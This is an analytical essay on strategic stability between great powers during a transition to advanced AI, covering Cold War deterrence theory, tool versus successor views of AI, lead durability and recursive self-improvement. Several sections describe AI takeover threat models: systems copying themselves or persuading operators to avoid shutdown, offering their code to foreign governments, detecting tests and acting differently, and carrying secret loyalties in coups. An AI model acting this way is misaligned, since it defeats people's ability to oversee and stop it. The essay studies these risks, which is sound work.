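# Strategic stability during a transition from human to machine-dominated intelligence

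## What strategic stability means, and what kind of transition is at issue

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up arms in a way that provokes its rivals. American strategists developed the idea around 1960 for nuclear weapons, and for most of its history it has concerned bombers, missiles and submarines. Analysts now also apply it to artificial intelligence. They worry about a period in which machines take over much of the thinking that people have so far done in war, research and government. During this transition, great powers might find it harder than before to avoid fighting each other, especially if the change happens faster in one country than in another.

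### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s, most Americans who thought about disarmament saw it as separate from military policy, if not its opposite. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that even claiming common interests with the Soviet Union could sound like softness on Communism.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this claim about weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay that *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005, he argued that the superpowers shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first. If each side's bombers sit exposed on a few airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy them, each side does much better by striking first than by being struck first. A war can then start even if neither side wants one, because each suspects that the other is about to attack and knows that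 the other has the same suspicion. In a book published the same year, Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Fewer weapons are therefore not always safer. A weapon that can only hurt cities gives neither side a reason to strike first, while an accurate missile that can destroy other missiles does, so the crueller weapon may be more stabilizing. Schelling also did not think that the two sides had to trust each other. He suspected that they would reach an understanding more easily if both openly admitted their distrust.

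Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the approach in a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control*, in 1961. Within weeks of President Kennedy's inauguration the book was in the hands of many of his new officials, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy. The same essay credits this way of thinking, with some hedging, as the intellectual basis of the 1972 treaties that limited missile defences and strategic arms. (Why limit defences? Because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, and so make that strike more attractive.)

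*Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a study of how different countries interpret strategic stability, notes that Washington and Moscow did not agree on a use of the term until 1990. Their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990) does not formally define stability but lists what they would seek in order to ensure it: forces better able to survive an attack, no incentive for a nuclear first strike, and an appropriate relationship between offence and defence. They also agreed to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with ten warheads is an attractive target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of his own, which also gives its owner a reason to fire it early. Finally, they promised further measures against war by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough", which could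 include a breakthrough in AI.

### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and the second strike

People have since come to use the term much more broadly. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports three senses distinguished by Edward Warner, an American arms-control official. In the narrowest, strategic stability means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. In a wider sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and in the widest, it means peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Acton defends a narrow sense, and he seems right to, because a term that covers every cause of war doesn't help to identify a particular one.

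The narrow sense has two parts. The first, crisis stability, is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. It was weak on 18 October 1969, at the height of a Sino-Soviet border crisis, when the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, put his country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Such an alert can protect forces by dispersing them, but it can also look like preparation for an attack. Acton adds that dispersal raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorized launch, particularly if field commanders receive the authority to fire.

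Arms-race stability means that states feel no pressure to expand or change their forces for fear that a rival might gain an edge. Until 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was content with a limited long-range force. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. According to Acton, this news helped push him to authorize a major build-up of long-range forces and to send existing missiles to Cuba. Sending the missiles led to the Cuban Missile Crisis within the year, so a failure of arms-race stability became a test of crisis stability.

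Acton regards the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, redeploy them within months or build more over years. If AI shortens the time needed to develop a new weapon, the gap between the slowest and fastest of these responses narrows.

Both stem from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Khrushchev saw his build-up as defensive, but the Americans saw it as a threat. Jervis calls crisis instability an extreme and fast-acting example of this dilemma.

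The standard remedy is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines that nobody can find are the usual means, and missiles on trucks are another. A little algebra shows why this helps. Suppose that a state in a crisis puts the probability of an imminent attack by its rival at $p$. Let $P$ be the value it places on continued peace, $F$ the value of a war in which it strikes first, and $S$ the value of a war in which the rival does, with $P > F > S$. Striking is worth $F$. Waiting is worth $pS + (1-p)P$. So the state does better to strike only if

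$$p > \frac{P-F}{P-S}.$$

In an invented example, a state values peace at 0, striking first at $F$ = −60, and suffering the first blow at −100. It then has reason to strike if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If both sides have submarines that would survive any attack, striking first spares the attacker little damage, so $F$ drops to perhaps −95 and the threshold rises to 95%. The submarines also ease the arms race, because a state whose retaliation will get through anyway has less need to match every new missile on the other side.

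Jervis noticed that the arms-control theorists focused on the difference between $F$ and $S$ and mostly ignored $P$, the value of a world in which war does not happen. A state that expects its position to deteriorate badly under peace can rationally attack even when going first brings only a slight advantage. In the example with exposed forces, if the value of peace falls from 0 to −50, the threshold falls from 60% to 20%, even though the weapons are unchanged. For AI, $P$ may be the most important term in the formula, since a government that expects its rival to acquire vastly superior machines may put a very low value on the peace that follows.

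Jervis also objected more generally that states go to war over political aims, and he found it hard to name even one war that both sides would have preferred to call off immediately after it started. Acton replies that defenders of the concept never claimed otherwise, and that once relations are bad enough, for whatever reason, to make nuclear use a realistic prospect, it is better if neither side feels pushed into it by fear of the other. This reply seems fair but modest, since it leaves stability as one safeguard among several. Governments have also not always wanted as much stability as possible, and may deliberately make a crisis more dangerous in order to win it. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a paper on the 1961 Berlin crisis in which Schelling himself advised Kennedy to plan for nuclear use to signal resolve and raise the risk to the Soviet side.

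### Stability between unequal arsenals

The Soviet Union and the United States had arsenals of roughly similar size when they signed the 1990 statement. China's arsenal has been far smaller than the American one, and Acton found that many Chinese writers doubted a concept built on balance and symmetry could apply to China and the United States. The traditional Chinese usage of "strategic stability" was also broader. The Carnegie Endowment's *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (2018) describes it as a judgement on the whole relationship between two states, including its political, diplomatic and economic sides.

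Chinese experts have since moved towards a narrower meaning, mutual nuclear vulnerability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on a possible race to superintelligence, reports that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which each country can still do the other unacceptable harm after being hit, even if one has far fewer warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interprets China's decades of work on a second-strike capability as an attempt to establish such a relationship with the United States.

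The arrangement has little margin, however, because a country with few missiles has more to fear from anything that might locate most of them or intercept the rest. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* notes that this is one reason Chinese scholars pay attention to missile defence and cyber weapons. AI that improved surveillance or interception would raise the same concern.

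The broad meaning of strategic stability is still in use. Cai, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has grown into a "complex" stability that involves more actors and more kinds of power, including AI. She cites a 2016 joint statement in which China and Russia objected to treating strategic stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman overlook this statement when they call the 1990 text the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. As of 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had failed to start an official dialogue on the subject with China because Chinese officials wanted to stabilize the political relationship first. So the two countries with the most at stake in AI had nothing comparable to the understanding that Washington and Moscow reached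 in 1990.

### What would pass from people to machines

The terms used for advanced AI are less settled than those used for missiles. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. People tend to raise the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay on AI in nuclear systems, recalls that scholars once thought a computer that could win at chess would be "smart", but regarded it as mere programming once it existed. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers use the word more loosely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr includes systems that perform thousands of functions only as well as people do, so superintelligence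 in his sense could arrive well before superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. According to Shulman and Armstrong (2011), once programs can substitute for people in almost every field, they can also substitute for AI researchers, and the systems they design can then design their successors. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the end point as systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Analysts disagree about whether the process would be abrupt. Mazarr expects a thousand incremental steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks this gradual pace would itself calm the great powers. Katzke and Futerman examine a sudden leap because they think only that would give one state a decisive military advantage.

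Whatever its speed, the transition could hand three different things over to machines. One is analysis, which means working out what is happening. Machines already did some of this in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Had he reported the attack as real, his superiors would have had to decide whether to retaliate in response to a computer error.

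Machines can take over part of the decision as well as the analysis. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Analysis and decision are harder to separate than they look, because an official who always accepts the machine's assessment has given up part of the decision, even if nobody ordered it.

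The third is the setting of goals, for which the Cold War offers no precedent. Perimeter, however automatic, served a purpose that Soviet officials had chosen. Katzke and Futerman point out that the designers of a superintelligent system would have to specify its goals adequately, and that the system might still fail to learn them. The result could be loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Older ways of assessing military technology leave this out. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, judges a technology by how fast it advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and whether it directly affects decisions in a crisis. Those are sensible tests for a hypersonic missile, which has no aims of its own. Whether they are enough for AI depends on whether it remains a tool of states or replaces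 the people who run them.

### How the worry developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people could. He added the condition that the machine should be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that rivalry would lead even governments terrified of superhuman machines to keep building them, because the economic and military advantages were too great to leave to others.

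Vinge's point is both a prediction and an argument against regulation, and Shulman (2009) took up the argument in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. Some authors wanted regulation to slow development so that there would be more time to make intelligent machines safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat this, and pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman asked how far the comparison holds, given the differences between intelligent software and nuclear weapons. One difference is in verification. In the 1990 statement, the two governments planned to check each other's compliance with satellites and other national means of surveillance, cooperative measures and on-site inspection. Those methods suit missiles, but it is much less clear how an inspector would count copies of a program.

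The debate has since gained official and academic institutions, but participants still disagree about where the danger lies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody can be sure how close a rival is. To settle this, we first need to know why a transition to machine intelligence would lead a great power to attack, race or lose control of its own systems, and what governments, companies or the machines' designers could do to remove those causes.

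## AI as an instrument of states or as a successor to human decision-makers

On the tool view, states or other human actors will continue to set advanced AI's goals and decide how to use it. On the successor view, advanced AI may replace humans in setting goals and making the decisive choices. The tool view is the stronger claim because it rules this out. Defenders of the successor view can accept that every system in use today is a tool, since they claim only that this may change.

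### Three tests

Three questions help distinguish an instrument of a state from a successor to human decision-makers: who sets the system's goals, who can overrule or stop it, and whose interests its actions serve. These are easy to answer for an ordinary missile, and also for Perimeter, since Soviet officials chose its purpose and could have dismantled it.

The question about goals is harder for AI because developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for behaviour they like. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that this leaves the reasons for the system's behaviour largely unknown, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A developer can therefore wrongly believe that she set the system's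 goal.

The power to overrule an AI system has to be practical as well as legal. A president with the legal authority to switch off the software that runs her country's air defences can hardly use it in a crisis if doing so would leave cities open to attack. She also needs a way to notice in time that the software is going wrong.

Knowing a system's goals and who controls it is not enough to tell whose interests it serves. A system can obey its owner perfectly and still harm everybody else. It is also possible that a system nobody controls would treat people well, and some philosophers expect a superintelligence to adopt the values that people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because intelligent minds may not converge on the same moral insights, and a system that recognized them might still not act on them. It seems best to use goals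 and control to decide whether a system is a tool, and interests to determine whose tool it is.

### Losing control of a system

The best-known way AI could replace human decision-makers is through loss of control. This could begin when designers reward a proxy for what they want and a capable system finds unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incidents in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. More power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help a system achieve almost any goal, so a system with an odd goal could end up competing with people for all three, even if it were not hostile. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

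An AI system would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because that would defeat almost any aim it had. It could copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to leave it running. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggested that it might also send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. If he is right, rivalry between states makes it easier for a system to escape, because some government may be willing to run it.

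There is little evidence on how likely AI is to take over from human decision-makers. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more, but the survey measured opinion, and seeking power falls well short of taking over. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it too thin to rule out an existential threat from power-seeking AI with the wrong goals, and also too thin to establish that the threat is large.

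### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that requires no rogue system and no sudden jump in capability. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people to run. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and workers spend that money on things they want. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far.

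If machines become better than people at the work states depend on, states no longer need people, and voting and striking lose much of their force. People may keep their formal authority. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to advise them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but no longer control society's direction, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure land, energy or food in competition with machines.

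People might well foresee gradual disempowerment and still fail to prevent it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in charge of defence and economic planning may fall behind a rival that hands more of both to machines. Great-power competition is therefore one cause of gradual disempowerment, and a government trying to protect its people from a rival state could weaken their hold on power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the process as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. This complicates diplomacy because a treaty needs an identifiable act to forbid.

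The argument depends heavily on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without saying so. If AI stalls before it can replace most workers and soldiers, governments will still need both. The historical comparison is also limited. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on oil or similar revenue. Rulers of these states tend to be less responsive to the public, although Norway, which had democratic institutions before it had oil, kept them. But these rulers are still human and have to keep elites and the army content. The comparison therefore does little to show that people as a whole can lose their influence, though it supports the claim that the public can.

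### Handing over on purpose

Some writers would welcome succession. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time before fading away like elderly parents. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and has since explained his reasoning in interviews. He argues that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented people, is inevitable, and that people should prepare for it rather than resist it.

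Sutton's first premise is about international politics, and the rest of his argument depends on it. If the leading powers could agree not to build such machines and verify compliance, the rest would not follow. Sutton may be right that they can't, but that is an empirical question. Even if building the machines is inevitable, it could still be bad. Moravec's comparison of the machines to children is meant to show that it would be good, but children share their parents' needs and feelings, and nobody knows whether a trained system would.

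A single laboratory or government could hand over power to a machine on behalf of billions of people who had not agreed to it. A rival state would see little difference between a deliberate handover and an accidental one, because in either case it would face a machine that no official in the other country could stop.

### Hard cases

An AI adviser whose advice a leader always follows is still a tool if the leader chose the aims and follows the advice because it has served them well, just as a chess program is a tool for a player who copies its moves. But a chess player finds out whether he has won, while a leader deciding whether a rival is preparing to attack may never learn whether the advice was right, and may have no way to check it except by asking another machine. The adviser can also shape the leader's aims by leaving out options. It therefore remains a tool only as long as the leader,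 besides approving each decision, has some independent source of knowledge and sometimes acts on it.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses how an army of machines loyal to one leader could help him seize a state. In the past, anyone who wanted to do this needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Machines that can replace them remove this obstacle. The leader may openly order systems that obey only him. Someone with access to the systems' development may instead give them secret loyalties, which the systems could then build into their successors. A small group could also gain the upper hand simply by having exclusive use of the most capable systems.

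Such an army is still a tool, because the leader sets its goals, can stop it, and benefits from it, but everyone else in the country has lost control. The tool view is therefore less comforting than it sounds. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a plotter would probably make it easier for the machines to take power for themselves, because he would have to rely on them to seize it and could not easily use people to keep them in check. If the machines handed him power as instructed, that would at least be evidence that their designers had made them obedient.

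The hardest case is a state whose economy no longer needs its citizens. Suppose taxes from AI companies fund the government, policing is automated and elections continue. Voters still formally set the goals and can change the government, but no government could switch the machines off without ruining the country, and officials have less reason each year to give voters what they want. If a few owners or ministers can still redirect the machines, the machines are their tools. If nobody can, because each ministry depends on systems that only other systems can interpret, the machines have replaced human decision-makers without a coup or a rebellion. Foreign governments might struggle to tell which had happened, because the state would have the same flag, constitution and ambassadors either way.

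### The case for the tool view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe current AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

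"AI as Normal Technology" argues in part that AI will take effect slowly, because new methods have little effect until someone turns them into products and organizations learn to use those products. Factory owners needed nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now two years old. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

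Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable AI system need not become a powerful one. They prefer to speak of capability and power because they think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that people decide what a system may do and can use AI themselves. In their view, those who fear superintelligence assume that capable systems will gain power, and then try to give those systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep the systems from gaining power. Engineers already have many ways to do this, such as audits, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, and rules that give each program only the access it needs. A system would also have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with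 major ones, so a robot that took "get paperclips as quickly as possible" as permission to steal would not be given more important work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to critics later in 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Scott Alexander, a writer who works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had been surprised that they said so little about AI systems improving AI. They answered that such improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also argued that controlling AI systems without relying on them to have the right goals does not seem especially hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. Because of the outside obstacles, they held, neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about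 their thesis, which makes their view consistent but rather difficult to test.

### The case against it

In the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is sufficient without alignment. They also object to setting aside risks as "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may turn out to be zero once more is known, and they count catastrophic misalignment as one such risk. But a government has to set policy before the question is settled, and it can't treat an unknown probability as zero.

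Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, claims that events have falsified both predictions or soon will. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. This counts against the broader idea that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already remarked about an earlier test.

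A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on dangerous systems failing in minor tasks first. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes a good record in minor tasks weaker evidence of how a system will behave in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they are right that developers can examine the inside of a system in a way that nobody can examine a spy. The most important technical disagreement between the two camps is probably whether developers will keep this advantage as the systems improve.

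Narayanan and Kapoor, though, explicitly exclude military AI, which matters most for relations between great powers, because they say it has unique dynamics and needs a deeper analysis. Their examples of successful control come from industries where regulators and customers punish failure. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence, while its more careful competitor Waymo prospered. Regulators have no such power over an air force. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a rule requiring human approval of every action tends either to make approval a formality or to lose out to a less safe alternative, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Even on their own terms, then, they make a strong case for the tool view in hospitals and car makers but mostly don't extend it to rival armies.

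### Anarchy, hierarchy and a machine at the top

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. Each state must ultimately protect itself, which gives rise to the security dilemma. Under hierarchy, one actor can command the others. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn the present anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. But if the superintelligence escaped control, it could take that position instead, above both the state that built it and that state's rivals.

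The slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote from Donald Trump, assumes that the winner will be a country. On their account, the United States and China could compete to win and both end up subordinate to AI. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The reply is sound, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is probable.

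Gradual disempowerment does not fit either kind of hierarchy. States with armies, alliances and borders could continue to compete under anarchy, with no authority above them, even after that competition had pushed their human officials out of important decisions.

### What each view implies for stability

If AI remains a tool, the parties to a crisis are still a handful of governments with nuclear weapons. Each can lose its cities, its independence or its hold on power, so threats of retaliation can still deter it. Governments can also make promises, although one whose power is growing may struggle to make them credible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help by monitoring arms-control agreements and enabling countries to bind themselves. An AI-enabled coup would complicate such agreements, because a rival might sign one with a president while the army secretly answered to someone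 else.

An uncontrolled AI system would be an additional party. It would have no cities or population to protect, so threats against such targets might not deter it much, although it would still depend on electricity and computers. A government cannot make promises on behalf of a system it cannot stop. Whether people and such a system could make credible promises to each other is a separate problem. After gradual disempowerment, the parties would look unchanged and ministers could still sign treaties, but they might be unable to carry them out if compliance meant turning off the machines their economy depended on.

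The successor view both weakens and strengthens the incentive to attack. If AI is a tool, continued peace loses value mainly for the side that is behind, which then has less reason to hold back. If a superintelligence might escape human control, peace loses value for both sides. They then share an interest in stopping development, much as the superpowers shared an interest in avoiding surprise attack. But either side could also see a reason to attack the other's project, even if it fully trusted the other's intentions, because good intentions would not keep the machine under control.

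Strategic stability therefore depends heavily on whether rival governments hold the same view of AI. A government that fears AI will replace human decision-makers might propose that all countries halt development. A rival that regards AI as a tool could easily see the proposal as an attempt to freeze the current balance of power, and might suspect the other side of continuing in secret.

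## Whether a lead in AI could give one state decisive power

A state that secretly broke an agreement to halt AI development would gain most if its lead gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that rivals in a technological race are usually months or years apart, so if AI went from human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete that jump before the next one began it. The leader could then use its head start to keep the others from catching up.

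In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive between the United States and China. He adds that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

For great powers, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capability can jump quickly.
2. The leading state keeps its lead long enough to use it.
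3. It can turn the lead into military power.
4. That power can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

Against a nuclear-armed rival, the argument fails if any one of these four premises is false. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely might multiply the four probabilities and get 24%. That would be too low if the premises are positively correlated, and to some extent they are, since a very fast jump would make the other three more likely.

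### How fast AI can improve AI

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power a developer needs to train a system of a given ability. On one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let $\dot A$ be the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the AI systems that help to improve it. If the number of researchers and chips stays constant, progress speeds up by itself when

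$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers how past discoveries affect new ones. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this term is well below 1. The second covers the feedback loop that worries people, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

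Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.4, that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows down unless somebody adds people or chips. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability sped up research by 1%, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate without more of either.

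Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9% per point and think it has been rising. That figure is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which may be wrong in either direction. On this estimate, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the margin is too small and uncertain to be very reassuring.

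Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published another kind of evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rated its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL5 on none of it.

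This is a steep rise, but Claude did much of the grading. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how its staff and AI systems carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review took a tenth of the original time and machines did everything else instantly, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

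Cunningham and colleagues discuss other possible bottlenecks, including data and the chips that researchers need for experiments. They also warn that AI might get better at the narrow skills of AI research without getting much better at anything else, in which case a dramatic acceleration inside a laboratory would do little for an army. However, they reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. A state would not need infinite capability to win a war, and a two-year spurt of growth that ended in a chip shortage might be enough.

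Outsiders may not be able to tell when such a spurt has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, finds that AI research can become self-amplifying before it visibly accelerates, and that it can also be fast without being self-amplifying. A rival government that watched only the pace of new models could miss a spurt that had begun, or think one had begun when it hadn't.

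Another reason to doubt the first premise is that the transition may be gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, in which case no single moment would offer one country hegemony. He argues that causes in biology and strategic decision-making are too tangled for even a hugely intelligent AI to have straightforward effects, and that where AI does help, people may still need years to validate a discovery or manufacture a product. He also expects developers to need new training methods and more varied combinations of chips, which would make progress even more uneven.

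Mazarr's argument is strong against the idea that a state could suddenly lead in everything at once, but a state might need a lead only in cyber operations and submarine detection for decisive power. Gradual progress can also be fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, capability can accelerate without a jump at any point. Mazarr accepts that his assessment would change if there turned out to be a single profound threshold along the way.

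### Whether a lead would last

The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. Suppose two states improve their AI at the same pace, with one six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A state that could not do much with a six-month lead today might therefore do a great deal with it during an intelligence explosion, even if the follower stayed only six months behind.

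The leading AI companies have so far stayed close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models answers better. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503 and Alibaba, the highest-ranked Chinese company, scored 1,449. Under the chess rating formula behind such scores, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 58% of the time. That gap is small, but votes on chat answers don't measure how well a model could design weapons, and the leaderboard can't cover what companies keep for their own use.

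Aschenbrenner expects China to be competitive in AI. He writes that it can build power stations faster than the United States, and in 2024 he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even a finished AI system. He concludes that the laboratories need much better security. If he is right that theft would be easy, a lead in AI is also much less durable than a lead in aircraft carriers, because AI can be stolen by copying files.

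Ideas also spread without theft. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when organizations share improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organization is. Several rivals would then accelerate together. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that countries well prepared for AI accidents and misuse could even overtake the early leader. That seems plausible as long as the leader hasn't already used its advantage to end the competition, which is the subject of the remaining two premises.

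### From better machines to a stronger army

Aschenbrenner's main evidence on military power is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

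He then supposes that superintelligence produces a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would be worth at least ten ordinary years, so a state two or three years ahead would have as large an advantage over its rivals as the coalition had over Iraq. The arithmetic is sound if progress can speed up that much, and most objections are to that assumption.

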